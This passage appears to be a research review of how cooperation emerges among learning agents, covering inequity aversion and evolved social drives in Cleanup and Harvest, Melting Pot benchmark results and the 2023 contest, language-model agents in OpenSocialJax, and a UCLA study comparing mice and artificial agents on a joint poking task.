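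Training with varied partners can also include a group reward. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, used meta-learning to find a learning rule instead of designing one. The resulting agent learns only from its own experience and had the highest average score in a tournament against established shaping methods. During the search, 40% of its games were against independent learners, 20% against players that nearly always cooperated or nearly always defected, and 40% against itself. In the games against itself, the search gave each player the average of the two players' rewards, which removes the dilemma. The agent's cooperation with copies of itself is therefore weak evidence that self-interest is enough for cooperation to emerge.

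Almost all these results also come from two-player games, where an agent can direct its response at the one partner who defected. *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) found that agents with a system of reputation and gossip clearly outperformed LOLA in a ten-agent game. An experiment that varied the number of agents and the share of each kind of partner would show how wide a range of populations supports cooperation. If cooperation appeared with 5% of fixed players as well as with 50%, it would be hard to argue that it depends on a special choice of partners.

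## Social drives that are built in or evolved

Experimenters can also add an intrinsic prosocial drive to the agents' reward function. Cooperation does not require one, since Geng and colleagues' patient learners cooperated when rewarded only for their own points, but a drive might make cooperation easier to learn or harder to lose. A designer can write the drive by hand or let simulated evolution produce it, though only simulated evolution can show whether competition favours such drives.

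### Cleanup and Harvest

Much of this research uses two grid-world games as described in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018). Five agents play for 1,000 steps. Each sees a 15-by-15-square window and earns a point for every apple it eats.

Cleanup is a larger version of CleanUp-lite, in which a dirty river slows the growth of apples and agents earn no reward for cleaning it. A new patch of waste appears every two steps on average, and each episode starts with so much waste that no apples grow. Agents have to leave the apple field to clear waste with their cleaning beam. Each agent would do best to stay among the apples while others clean, but if they all stay, none of them gets any apples.

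Harvest resembles Perolat and colleagues' orchard. An empty spot has a 5% chance per step of growing an apple if at least three other apples lie within two squares, 2% if there are two, 0.5% if there is one, and 0% if there are none. Agents in Harvest therefore have to hold back from picking apples, whereas Cleanup requires them to work for the group. In both games an agent can fine another, in which case it loses 1 point and its target loses 50.

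### Guilt and envy

Hughes and colleagues took their drive from an economic model of people who dislike unequal outcomes. In a group of $N$ agents, agent $i$ receives

$$U_i = r_i - \alpha_i E_i - \beta_i G_i,$$

where

$$E_i = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j:\,r_j>r_i}(r_j-r_i), \qquad G_i = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j:\,r_j<r_i}(r_i-r_j).$$

Here $r_i$ is the agent's own points and $r_j$ is the points of another agent $j$. $E_i$ is how far agent $i$ is behind agents with more points, averaged over all the other agents. $G_i$ is how far it is ahead of agents with fewer points, averaged the same way. $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$ set the penalties for being behind and ahead, which Hughes and colleagues compare to envy and guilt. The best results came with $\alpha = 5$ and $\beta = 0.05$. With those values, three agents that have 10, 4 and 1 points receive the following rewards.

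| Agent | Points | Envy penalty | Guilt penalty | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0.025 × (6 + 9) = 0.375 | 9.625 |
| B | 4 | 2.5 × 6 = 15 | 0.025 × 3 = 0.075 | −11.075 |
| C | 1 | 2.5 × (9 + 3) = 30 | 0 | −29 |

If B fines A, B drops to 3 points and A to −40. B's envy penalty disappears and its guilt penalty rises to 1.125, so its reward increases from −11.075 to 1.875. Envy can therefore make punishing others worthwhile even when the punisher loses points.

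Agents in the grid worlds eat at different moments, so the formula compares running totals of reward that decay over time. Each apple therefore adds to an agent's guilt over many steps, which makes guilt stronger than it looks from its small weight, $\beta$. If a total keeps 97.5% of its value at each step, one apple counts $1 + 0.975 + 0.975^2 + \dots = 40$ times. At $\beta = 0.05$, an agent that stays ahead of everyone else loses $0.05 \times 40 = 2$ points for an apple that earned it 1.

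Agents with neither the guilt penalty nor the envy penalty did badly in both games. Guilt helped in Cleanup, where two agents in each group of five regularly cleared large amounts of waste. Envy did not help there, because fining an agent does not make cleaning more attractive. In Harvest, envy helped much more than guilt, and a single envious agent was enough, since it fined those who took too many apples, but the fines greatly reduced the group's total reward. Guilt worked only when most of the group had it, because selfish agents could exploit the guilty ones.

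When Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalties, the benefits disappeared. The drives evidently worked partly by giving agents an immediate signal of harm that would not affect their points until much later.

In another test, one agent had all the apples and a button that sent the uneaten ones to an agent in another room. Pressing the button could only reduce the agent's own points. Selfish agents did not press it, but guilty agents often did, so their generosity was not a means of earning more points.

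### Estimating how others are doing

Hughes and colleagues' agents could observe one another's points, which real agents rarely can. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) replaces this information with an estimate. Each agent learns to predict its own reward, then applies the prediction to what it sees others do. An agent that has earned a point for eating an apple will assume that another agent also earns a point for eating one. The method still gives agents access to the others' observations and actions during training, and the estimates can match the true rewards only if all agents earn points in the same way.

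Mohamed and colleagues tuned their agents on three random seeds and tested them on eight new ones. In a game called Escape Room, at least three of five agents must pull a lever, losing 1 point each, before agents at a door can earn 10 points each. With three agents at the lever and two at the door, the group earns the maximum of $2 \times 10 - 3 = 17$. Selfish agents never learned to pull the lever. Agents with a drive to benefit others reached 17, whether they used estimated or true rewards, but the same agents lost points pulling the lever every time.

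In Cleanup, agents that valued the others' true rewards collected the most apples, 1,530 per episode, but the poorest agent got none and two agents did 96% of the cleaning. Inequity-averse agents that used estimates, including a forecast of what each agent would soon earn, collected about 12% fewer apples but divided the apples and the cleaning almost equally.

Inequity aversion worked less well in Harvest. With seven agents and access to true rewards, inequity-averse groups averaged −1,935 points because agents almost stopped harvesting or fined one another. Hughes and colleagues had found that envy helped in this game, but they used five agents and a different learning algorithm. Agents that simply valued others' estimated rewards harvested twice as much as selfish agents.

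### Combining altruism with fairness

Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, gave pairs of agents a drive that combines concern for the partner with a preference for equality. In Cleanup, an agent that expects to collect $R_{\text{self}}$ points while its partner collects $R_{\text{other}}$ has the objective

$$\left(0.3\,R_{\text{self}}^{0.2} + 0.7\,R_{\text{other}}^{0.2}\right)^{5}.$$

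If the agent and its partner divide ten points, the agent's reward is 2.15 when it gets nine of them, 5 when they split them evenly and 5.12 when the partner gets nine. The agent does slightly better by giving away nine points than by sharing equally, so the designers built in a great deal of altruism.

Wei and colleagues trained pairs of agents with a drive that combines altruism and a preference for equality. In a version of Cleanup whose cleaning beam failed half the time, both agents cleaned in nine of ten runs with this drive, but in only two of ten with inequity aversion. Selfish pairs always ended with one cleaner and one free rider, as did pairs in which each agent received the average of both agents' points. Averaging the points removes the dilemma, so selfishness cannot explain why the pairs with averaged points failed to share the work. When the two parts of the drive were varied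 separately, more altruism increased the total amount of cleaning, while a stronger preference for equality spread the work without increasing it.

### When the size of rewards changes

Another approach is to let agents reward or penalize one another. In *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) tested whether such schemes still work when the rewards change in size during training. Their prisoner's dilemma has the same payoffs as Foerster and colleagues': −1 each for mutual cooperation, −2 each for mutual defection, and, when only one agent defects, 0 for the defector and −3 for the other. In an older scheme called MATE, agents exchange tokens of fixed value, and cooperation is worthwhile in this game only if a token is worth at least 1. If all the payoffs grow fivefold, as they did in one of the tests, a token must be worth at least 5.

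Altmann and colleagues' own scheme, DRIVE, calculates the payments from current rewards:

1. An agent that has done at least as well as it expected reports its reward to its neighbours.
2. Each neighbour subtracts this report from its own recent average and sends back the difference.
3. With two agents, the one that reported adds the difference to its reward, and the neighbour subtracts it from its own.

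If a defector reports 0 to a victim whose average is −3, the difference is −3. The defector ends up with −3 and the victim with 0, so defecting on a cooperator is worse than cooperating, whatever the scale of the rewards. In 20 runs of each experiment, DRIVE maintained cooperation under four schedules of changing rewards, apart from brief dips when one schedule took the rewards close to zero. Cooperation under MATE deteriorated in nearly every case. But DRIVE depends on honest reports, and if no agent follows the protocol, the original dilemma returns.

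Altmann and colleagues found that inequity aversion also did poorly, but the scale of the rewards is probably not the reason. Multiplying everyone's points by five also multiplies $U_i$ by five, so the best choice stays the same. In their prisoner's dilemma, a lone defector with $\beta = 0.05$ receives $0 - 0.05 \times 3 = -0.15$, which is still more than the −1 for cooperating. Guilt would deter defection only if $\beta$ exceeded one-third.

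### Does a built-in drive assume the answer?

If an agent's reward rises when others do well, it is unsurprising that it learns to help them. Hughes and colleagues make this objection to rewarding every agent for the group's total, which they say "assumes away the problem of emergent altruism". The objection also applies in part to their own work, because they chose the agents' social drive and searched for weights that worked.

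The objection applies most clearly to DRIVE, whose incentives make cooperation the better choice whatever the partner does. It applies less to the work on inequity aversion, where the results did not follow from the drive alone. Guilt was effective in Cleanup but not in Harvest, and envy helped one group in Harvest and ruined another. These experiments provide evidence about which drives are sufficient in which environments, but not about whether competing agents would acquire such drives.

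### Letting evolution choose the drive

Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, tested this by letting the drive evolve. Each agent has a policy network, which chooses its actions, and a much smaller reward network, which calculates an intrinsic reward from how the five players are doing:

$$u_i = v^{T}\sigma(W^{T}f_i + b).$$

The list $f_i$ contains a running total of each player's points, starting with agent $i$'s own, in which older points count for less. The function $\sigma$ replaces negative numbers with zero. Together, $W$, $b$ and $v$ hold 14 adjustable numbers, which determine whether another agent's success is rewarding, unpleasant or irrelevant to agent $i$.

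The two networks change on different timescales. During an agent's lifetime, its policy network learns by reinforcement from the sum of its own points and the intrinsic reward, while the reward network stays fixed. Across generations, selection changes the reward network:

1. The program draws groups of five from a population of 50 agents and plays 500 games in parallel.
2. It keeps a running average of the points from each game, counting apples and fines but not the intrinsic reward. This average is the fitness score.
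3. After a warm-up of four million steps, networks with high scores replace those with low scores, and mutation occasionally shifts a number in a reward network by 0.1.

A drive can therefore survive only if it changes what agents learn in a way that brings in more points; making an agent's own rewards larger is not enough. Unlike animals, the copies also inherit what their parents learned, because the program copies the trained policy network.

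Wang and colleagues compared three ways of forming groups and scoring reward networks.

| Arrangement | Who plays together | Fitness of a reward network | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual drives, random groups | Any five agents | Its owner's points | Little or no improvement |
| Individual drives, sorted groups | Agents with similar records of cooperation | Its owner's points | Cooperation |
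| Shared drive, random groups | Any five agents, all using one reward network | The group's total points | Cooperation |

Without reward networks, groups earned about 0 points in Cleanup and 400 in Harvest. Individual drives in random groups did no better in Cleanup and only moderately better in Harvest. Sorting the agents allowed individual drives to succeed, but sorting without any drive did not help. Shared drives worked even in random groups.

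The program ranked the agents by how much they had cleaned in the last Cleanup episode, or by how far their points fell below the group's average in Harvest. The Harvest measure would also class an incompetent agent as cooperative.

Evolution also produced different shared drives for the two games. In Cleanup, one of the reward network's two output weights shrank almost to zero, which Wang and colleagues interpret as a simple drive that makes other agents' success rewarding. In Harvest, both weights became large and had opposite signs. Wang and colleagues suggest these agents needed a more complicated drive that also responded to others taking too many apples. Harvest groups with this drive fined each other less than groups with individual drives.

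### Why the grouping decides the result

Suppose a drive makes an agent clean. The agent gives up 3 apples to clean, and cleaning produces 5 apples, one for each member of its group. In random groups, agents with and without the drive have the same number of other cleaners in their group on average, so those with the drive end up 2 apples behind and selection removes it. In perfectly sorted groups, each agent in a group of cleaners gains 2 apples and each agent in a group of non-cleaners gains none, so selection favours the drive. Selection also favours the drive if all five agents share it and selection depends on their total, because the group earns 10 apples with the drive and none without it.

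Partial sorting can also be enough. Let $a$ be the probability that a groupmate of an agent with the drive also has it, minus the probability that a groupmate of an agent without the drive has it. An agent with the drive gains $4a$ apples from having more groupmates who share it and loses 2 by cleaning, so the drive spreads only if $a$ is greater than one-half.

Wang and colleagues' results are strong evidence that prosocial drives depend on how a population is organized. The games, the learning method and the possible drives were the same in all three arrangements, but selection produced effective drives in only two. Similarly, Millidge's argument that cooperative groups defeat groups of squabbling individuals holds only if competition between groups matters more than competition within them.

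The shared-drive experiment only partly avoids the objection that it assumed the answer. Wang and colleagues did not write the drive themselves, but they selected it by the group's total score, which moves the group reward from the agents' lifetimes to their evolution. They also gave all five players the same reward network, so a player with a selfish network could never exploit one with a generous network. The experiment with sorted groups avoids the objection more fully, because each agent's fitness depended on its own points. But the program sorted the agents using an accurate measure of their cooperation, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge is not normally available.

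A supporter of convergence could reply that such arrangements are common. Relatives often live together, groups exclude cheats, and copies of one AI system may share a reward function. Wang and colleagues compare the shared network to a cultural norm that spreads when the groups that hold it do well. The case for convergence would be much stronger if the shared drive survived a harder experiment, one that let agents choose their own partners or put one agent with a selfish reward network into each group that shares the drive.

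### Helping relatives

Kinship can meet the condition on grouping without a matchmaker. In *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025) gave each of 64 Q-learners a different set of six genes. An agent's reward was its own payoff plus $h$ times its partner's, where $h$ was the fraction of genes they shared. Agents followed Hamilton's rule from biology, cooperating with partners for whom $h$ exceeded $c/b$, the ratio of cost to benefit. When the reward didn't include the partner's payoff, they all defected. However, the rule follows from the reward function, since cooperating changes an agent's reward by $hb - c$. The experiment shows that Q-learners can learn to follow the rule, but not that concern for relatives emerges.

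*Emergent kin selection of altruistic feeding via non-episodic neuroevolution* (2024) comes closer to showing that. Its agents could move, eat, feed a neighbour or reproduce, and their neural networks evolved continuously, with no reward for altruism. The agents evolved to feed their neighbours, favouring kin. The objection applies less to this experiment than to Wang and colleagues', because the agents became related through their own reproduction and no program scored groups. However, the designers provided feeding as a ready-made action, which is easier to evolve than a long sequence such as walking to a river and cleaning it. The behaviour itself also evolved, so the experiment does not show that evolution would produce a social drive from which agents then learn.

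### Drives that are switched off before the test

Baker (2020), in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, gave agents social drives during training and removed them for the test. At the start of each training episode, Baker put agents into random teams and gave each agent random weights on its own and its teammates' points. Each agent received a noisy report of these weights. The amount of noise varied between agents, so one agent might know that it shared rewards with its partner while the partner was unsure.

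In Baker's prisoner's dilemma, a player who cooperates loses 2 points and gives the other player 4. In a single round, cooperating is therefore the better choice if the partner's points have more than a third of the weight in the agent's reward. The random weights put some agents above this threshold and others below it, so an agent that doesn't know which kind of partner it has can find out from the partner's moves.

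Selfish agents trained without this procedure ended up always defecting. Those trained with it cooperated with each other even when the test rewarded them only for their own points, and they defected more against a player that always defected than against one that always cooperated. Baker then changed the training to find out why. When both agents received the same noisy report, they ended up defecting. When the reports differed but were equally noisy, the agents cooperated but often kept cooperating with a constant defector. The difference in what agents knew was therefore important for reciprocity, as in Weis and colleagues' experiments with partners of unknown type.

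The objection applies less to Baker's agents than to those of Hughes and colleagues, because no social drive affects the rewards of Baker's agents during testing. But they learned in an environment where many partners had such drives. Baker did not report whether cooperation would survive prolonged further training on selfish rewards alone. If cooperation faded, the random drives would have to stay in the environment for it to last.

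The same procedure also led to cooperation in Cleanup and Harvest, but the uncertainty made no difference in those games. In a three-player version of the prisoner's dilemma, some agents learned to treat a player according to how that player had treated others. This happened only when the training included uncertainty, and the best results required agents to play often against earlier versions of their policies.

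Baker also tested whether agents would form teams. Five agents played a game called Prisoner's Buddy, in which two agents earn 2 points each if they choose each other. An agent whose choice is not returned loses 2 points, and the agent it chose gains 1. Selfish agents formed no teams and earned nothing, while agents trained with random drives formed pairs that often lasted the whole episode.

In a harder game, Oasis, three agents compete for food that can keep only two of them alive. The selfish agents each died about equally often. Agents with random drives died less often overall, but a single agent accounted for up to 90% of the deaths because the other two formed an alliance and mostly kept it away from the food.

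## Melting Pot and cooperation with unfamiliar partners

Most of the agents in these experiments played only with partners they had trained with, so they may have learned just each other's habits. *PopGen* (2026) gives an example from Overcooked, a game in which players cook together for a team reward and so gain nothing by letting the team down. Two common training methods produced practice partners that mostly fetched onions. Agents trained with these partners rarely had to fetch onions themselves, and they failed to do so with new partners.

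In a social dilemma, an agent that always cooperates and one that reciprocates behave identically with a cooperative partner, and only an unfamiliar partner that defects will reveal the difference. Calvano and colleagues' pricing algorithms lost most of their collusive profit when they met new rivals, although they could relearn. Melting Pot, which Google DeepMind released in 2021, is the best-known test with held-out partners, meaning partners that an agent meets only at test time.

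### The protocol

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) compares the problem to one faced by a company making self-driving cars. The company does not know whether its cars will be most of the traffic or a small minority among human drivers and rival makes, and they have to drive well in both cases.

In Melting Pot, the substrate is the physical game, including its map, objects and rules. The agents under test are the focal population. Researchers can train them on the substrate by any method and for any length of time. The background population consists of bots that the focal agents never meet in training. A test scenario puts focal agents and bots into the same game, and the score is the focal agents' average reward. The focal agents' networks do not change during the test, though agents with memory can still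 adapt to what they have seen.

In resident mode the focal agents are the majority, which tests whether their way of cooperating still works with a few unfamiliar bots. In visitor mode they are the minority, sometimes a single agent, and have to fit in with the bots. The first version of Melting Pot also had scenarios in which every player was a copy of one agent, which exposed agents that had specialized too much. In a game about keeping chemical reactions going, one group averaged 238 points with its training partners, but its members averaged 1.5 when they played with copies of themselves.

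People design each bot by deciding how it should behave, writing a reward function that produces this behaviour, training the bot and checking it over 10 to 30 episodes. For more complicated behaviour, they train several simple skills and write a short program that switches between them. One bot in Clean Up (Melting Pot's version of Cleanup) cleans the river only while others are cleaning.

Some bots look more trusting than they are. In one version of Harvest, each walled orchard has two entrances, so two agents have to guard it together and trust each other not to strip the trees. Because it was hard to train agents to do this, Leibo and colleagues instead penalized the bots during training for crossing an invisible line down the middle of the orchard. Each bot then guarded one entrance and ate only from its own side, as a trustworthy partner would. A focal agent's good behaviour could also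 have an unexpected cause, and the score would not reveal it.

### A lone visitor among seven cooperators

In *Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix*, eight players collect "cooperate" and "defect" tokens and zap one another to trigger a round of the prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs are $T = 4$, $R = 3$, $P = 1$ and $S = 0$. Each player's move is a mixture in proportion to the tokens it carries. One scenario places a single focal agent among seven bots that nearly always cooperate:

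1. The visitor collects one cooperate token and three defect tokens, so its move is 25% cooperation and 75% defection.
2. It zaps a bot that carries only cooperate tokens.
3. The visitor earns $0.25 \times 3 + 0.75 \times 4 = 3.75$ points and the bot earns $0.25 \times 3 + 0.75 \times 0 = 0.75$.
4. The game removes the bot for 200 steps, because it earned less, and empties its inventory. The visitor keeps its tokens and can look for another bot.
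5. After 1,000 steps the episode ends, and the visitor's total, averaged over many episodes, is the raw score.

Agents trained on their own points with A3C, a standard learning algorithm, scored 30.9. To put this on a common scale, Leibo and colleagues compared it with an agent that moved at random, which scored 1.9, and an "exploiter" that had trained in this very scenario, which scored 55.7. The normalized score is therefore

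$$\frac{30.9 - 1.9}{55.7 - 1.9} = 0.54.$$

A3C agents trained on the group's average reward scored 5.7, or 0.07 after normalization. According to the scenario's description, a rational visitor should exploit the bots by collecting defect tokens, so a high score here indicates successful exploitation. Melting Pot deliberately covers competition as well as cooperation, so the average across scenarios does not measure cooperation.

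### When training and test scores disagree

The first version of Melting Pot had 21 games and about 85 scenarios. Leibo and colleagues tested A3C, V-MPO (a newer general-purpose algorithm) and OPRE (designed for games with several agents), each with individual rewards and with a shared group reward. The table shows the average points per focal agent in the prisoner's dilemma game.

| Algorithm and reward | With training partners | Alone among seven cooperators | Six agents with two defectors |
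|---|---|---|---|
| A3C, own points | 7.1 | 30.9 | 7.4 |
| A3C, group reward | 20.0 | 5.7 | 6.3 |
| OPRE, own points | 7.1 | 28.2 | 7.3 |
| OPRE, group reward | 22.8 | 5.5 | 6.6 |
| V-MPO, own points | 7.3 | 21.3 | 7.0 |
| V-MPO, group reward | 18.6 | 6.0 | 6.2 |

Agents trained on the group reward did much better than selfish agents in training, but two defectors among eight players cut their average score by about two-thirds, to slightly less than selfish agents earned. Leibo and colleagues say similar drops in other games happened because these agents had learned only to cooperate, which made them easy for defectors to exploit.

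That cannot be the whole explanation, because the same agents also did badly among seven cooperators. The rule for ties may be partly responsible. When two pure cooperators meet, both earn 3 points and the game removes the one that was zapped. An agent with a group reward gains little by being the one that stays, so it may never have learned to fire first.

The group reward was more useful in other games. In Clean Up, agents trained on their own points earned nothing even with their training partners, while V-MPO agents with a group reward earned 189 each. When three free riders joined four of these agents, the four still earned 28 each, and selfish agents in their place earned nothing. In an open version of Harvest with 16 players, the result depended on the number of hostile bots:

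| V-MPO agents in open Harvest | No bots | Two hostile bots | Six hostile bots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own points | 16.3 | 16.2 | 15.9 |
| Group reward | 65.7 | 24.5 | 13.4 |

These results are evidence against convergence, at least for standard algorithms, because agents rewarded for their own points did not learn to keep the river clean or preserve the orchard. Agents trained on the group reward did cooperate, but strangers could easily disrupt their cooperation. Millidge's argument depends on agents that can police defection, and these agents had little reason to learn how because everyone they met during training shared their reward.

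*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded the suite to more than 50 games and 250 scenarios and allowed players to have different roles. Agapiou and colleagues tested OPRE, V-MPO and an improved version of A3C, with three training runs per game. A3C had ranked last of the three in 2021, but the improved version ranked first. They think this was mainly because they added a component that rescales rewards, so a ranking on Melting Pot can depend on technical details that have little to do with social skill.

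Normalized scores can also be misleading. In the Coin Game, every algorithm seemed to do well because the random agent did so badly, but none had learned to cooperate. In one cooking scenario, the random agent beat all the trained agents because they interfered with the competent bots, while it stayed out of the way.

### The 2023 contest

A contest in 2023 invited outside teams to do better. Trivedi, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Melting Pot Contest*, report that it attracted more than 600 participants. The organizers chose four games:

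- *Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix*, with eight players.
- *Clean Up*, with seven.
- *Allelopathic Harvest*, in which 16 players prefer different colours of berry but the berries ripen fastest if everyone plants the same colour.
- *Territory: Rooms*, in which nine players start in separate rooms and can either claim the resources there or break through the walls and attack their neighbours.

In the development phase, 73 teams submitted agents for 22 public scenarios. In the final, 23 teams competed on 51 new scenarios, and eight beat the best earlier algorithm. Several of the leading teams used reinforcement learning. They adjusted the rewards to encourage useful behaviour, shared one network among all their agents, or trained on the sum of everyone's points.

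The winning team used no learning and instead wrote separate rules for each game, which the *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* describes. In Territory, its agents began with a fixed sequence of turns and beam shots. They identified any neighbour that did not perform the sequence as a stranger and attacked it if they could reach it. In Clean Up, they lined up along the west wall, and at step 35 the two nearest the river became cleaners while the others went to eat. In the prisoner's dilemma, they preferred defect tokens and challenged the nearest player.

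Trivedi and colleagues define cooperative intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals in ways that also promote social welfare. The contest scored only the achievement of goals, because the bots' rewards did not count. High-scoring teams often left the bots badly off, especially when the teams used hand-written rules. In one recorded game, two focal agents killed the only bot and then shared the territory peacefully. The top two teams also earned their rank in a few games and did badly in others. Trivedi and colleagues conclude that they should have ranked the teams game by game and included measures of everyone's welfare, and they describe Melting Pot as "an unsolved problem".

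### Inferring abilities from scores

The organizers had labelled each scenario with the social demands it made, such as reciprocity, forgiveness or following a convention. Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, used these labels to estimate what each entry was good at. They started with 16 demands and kept seven, after removing duplicates and any demand that did not go with lower scores. Their model predicts an entry's score in a scenario, on a scale from 0 to 1, by multiplying seven numbers:

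$$\Lambda = \prod_{j=1}^{7} \lambda_j, \qquad \lambda_j = \begin{cases} \theta_j & \text{if the scenario makes demand } j \\ \rho & \text{if it does not} \end{cases}$$

Here $\theta_j$ is the entry's ability to meet demand $j$, and $\rho$ is its base rate, which reflects how well it does when a demand is absent. For an entry with a base rate of 0.95 and a reciprocity ability of 0.6, the model predicts a score of $0.95^7 = 0.70$ in a scenario with no social demands and $0.95^6 \times 0.6 = 0.44$ in one that requires only reciprocity.

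The high-scoring entries stood out for their base rates, meaning they did best in scenarios that made no social demands. Some lower-scoring entries had clearly higher estimates for reciprocity and for following conventions. Tešić and colleagues suggest that leading teams, including some that used learning, may have gained much of their advantage in scenarios where cooperation helped little.

This supports the organizers' doubts about the ranking, but the model's estimates of individual abilities are less certain. "Reciprocity" here means scoring well in scenarios that someone labelled as requiring it, and nobody checked whether the agents returned favours. Some labels applied to only a few scenarios. The model also doesn't account for which game a scenario belongs to, so an entry that was simply good at one game could appear to have whatever ability that game's scenarios were labelled as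 requiring.

### Faster games and newer agents

Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) say in *SocialJax* that training agents on Melting Pot can require more than 1,000 processors, and that the code for the original test algorithms is not public. They rebuilt nine social dilemmas to run on graphics chips, and training became at least 50 times faster. They also count cooperative acts directly, such as how many river squares agents clean or how many apples they leave on the map. These counts can distinguish an agent that contributes from one that earns the same reward by free riding.

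Researchers still use the original suite, but not always its held-out partners. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) tested agents in a two-player mining game with three official bots that the agents had not met in training. *CoDreamer* (2024) left out the test scenarios and gave all agents the sum of their rewards, so its agents met no unfamiliar partners and faced no social dilemma. A reported score of 100% does not necessarily mean that a game is solved. *Metric-Gradient Projection for Stable Multi-Agent Policy Learning* (2026) reports 100% for its method in Clean Up and two other games, but an older method gets 0% in all three. The scale therefore probably runs from the worst method in the comparison to the best.

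The newest successor, *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026), tested teams of five language-model agents in versions of Clean Up and Harvest with hidden rules, such as which pair of tools removes which kind of waste. Each team played five trials on the same map. The agents could not talk to one another, but each could carry notes from one trial to the next.

When all five agents were copies of the same model, nearly every team in Clean Up came to rely on fewer cleaners over successive trials. Some agents wrote in their notes that they could leave the cleaning to others. In Harvest, all eight models ate the last apple before the trial ended. Claude Opus 5.5 made the orchard last much longer than the others did, but from the third trial on, nearly all its agents had concluded that holding back was not worthwhile.

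Guo and colleagues then put five different models into one team. In Clean Up, the Claude agent kept cleaning while two of the others almost stopped. The mixed team collected more apples than any single-model team except Claude's, but the Claude agent earned far less than it had in a team of its own copies. In Harvest, it stopped leaving apples to regrow, and the orchard ran out as quickly as it did with the weaker models. "Leaving apples there to regrow is futile," it wrote. "Eat fast." The experiment used only three random seeds per game, but it is direct evidence that the same agent can conserve a resource with some partners and deplete it with others.

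The note suggests that the restraint in Harvest was instrumental. The cleaning is harder to interpret. No apples grow for anyone unless the river is clean, so a selfish agent might also clean if too few others would, even though cleaning looks generous. One way to test for selfishness would be to close the orchard to the cleaner, so that its work benefited only the other agents.

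## Mice and artificial agents trained on the same task

The learners in all these experiments were computer programs, and many used closely related algorithms. If animals learned to cooperate in similar ways, that would be better evidence of convergence. A group at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) trained pairs of mice and pairs of artificial agents on matching tasks to compare them. In UCLA Health's own account, *Study reveals how mice and AI learn to cooperate*, senior author Weizhe Hong says the parallels suggest "fundamental computational principles underlying cooperation". The experiments support a narrower conclusion, because neither the mice nor the agents could gain by not cooperating.

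### The poking task

In *Neural basis of cooperative behavior in biological and artificial intelligence systems*, Jiang, Gu and colleagues (2026) put two thirsty mice side by side in a chamber, with a clear, perforated divider between them. Each mouse had a hole for its nose at one end and a water spout at the other. The mice first learned separately to poke the hole for water. Then neither got water unless both poked within a set time of each other. The time allowed was 3 seconds for the first 5 daily sessions, 1.5 seconds for the next 10 and 0.75 seconds for the last 15.

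Two mice that poke often will sometimes poke together by chance. To estimate how often, the researchers shuffled segments of one mouse's record 1,000 times and left the other's unchanged. Of 38 pairs, 76% eventually coordinated better than chance, and 12 did much better. Ten trained pairs coordinated much less well when an opaque divider replaced the clear one, so they had evidently been watching each other and not just keeping to a rhythm.

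The artificial agents lived in a grid of 8 by 8 squares, with one agent in each half. Each agent had a recurrent neural network, which carries information from one step to the next, with 256 units. Its input gave the positions of both agents, both poking squares and the agent's own water square. These squares moved after every successful trial, so no agent could succeed by memorizing a route. Ten pairs trained with PPO, and each agent updated its own network. They practised separately for 16 million steps and then together for another 16 million, with the reward

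$$4N_{\text{correct}} - 0.5N_{\text{miss}} - 0.1N_{\text{steps}}.$$

$N_{\text{correct}}$ is the number of times the agents poked within two steps of each other and then drank, $N_{\text{miss}}$ is the number of lone pokes, and $N_{\text{steps}}$ is the number of other steps.

### Learning to wait

Both the mice and the agents learned to wait for their partners. A mouse that reached the poking end first increasingly stayed there without poking until its partner arrived. An agent stood still or backed away when its partner still had far to go. The reward function has no term for waiting, so this behaviour emerged, although it can earn an agent more points. If an agent is next to its poking square and its partner is five steps from its own, the agent loses 0.5 points for a miss by poking at once. Waiting three steps loses it only 0.3 points and allows both agents to earn 4.

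The mice also spent more time on their partner's side of the chamber, and they pushed their noses towards each other through the divider more than twice as much as before. Jiang and colleagues did not expect the agents to do either, since the program gave them their partner's position directly. The mice and agents were therefore similar mainly in their waiting and timing.

To look for similarities between the internal activity of the mice and the agents, Jiang and colleagues gave mice a protein that makes neurons glow when they are active. They then used miniature microscopes to record 12,798 neurons in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region near the front of the brain, in 17 pairs of mice. Some neurons tracked how far the partner was from its poking hole. The opaque divider reduced the proportion of these neurons by 76%, but the proportion that tracked the mouse's own position by only 23%.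 Mice with more partner-tracking neurons coordinated better, though this accounted for only about 18% of the variation in coordination.

Each agent's network also carried more information about its partner once rewards depended on both agents. Some units, which Jiang and colleagues call "hold" units, were most active when an agent was close to its poking square and its partner was far away. "Proceed" units were most active when both agents were close.

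### Testing what the units do

These correlations do not prove that the learners used the information. Two agents that approach their squares together are usually at similar distances from them, so a unit that tracked only its own agent's position would also correlate with the partner's. Jiang and colleagues corrected for this overlap in some of their analyses. But even a unit that tracked the partner might not affect the agent's behavior. Disabling the unit tests this directly, because if the agent behaves as before, it did not need the unit.

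The researchers set as many as 40 units in each agent's network to zero. In mice, they used a virus to make neurons in the anterior cingulate cortex sensitive to a drug, then injected the drug to suppress those neurons' activity.

| What the researchers disrupted | Successful joint pokes | Misses | Total pokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mice: anterior cingulate cortex | Fell | No significant change | No significant change |
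| Agents: hold units | Fell | Rose | Little change |
| Agents: proceed units | Fell | Did not rise | Fell by 73% |
| Agents: random units | Little change | Little change | Little change |

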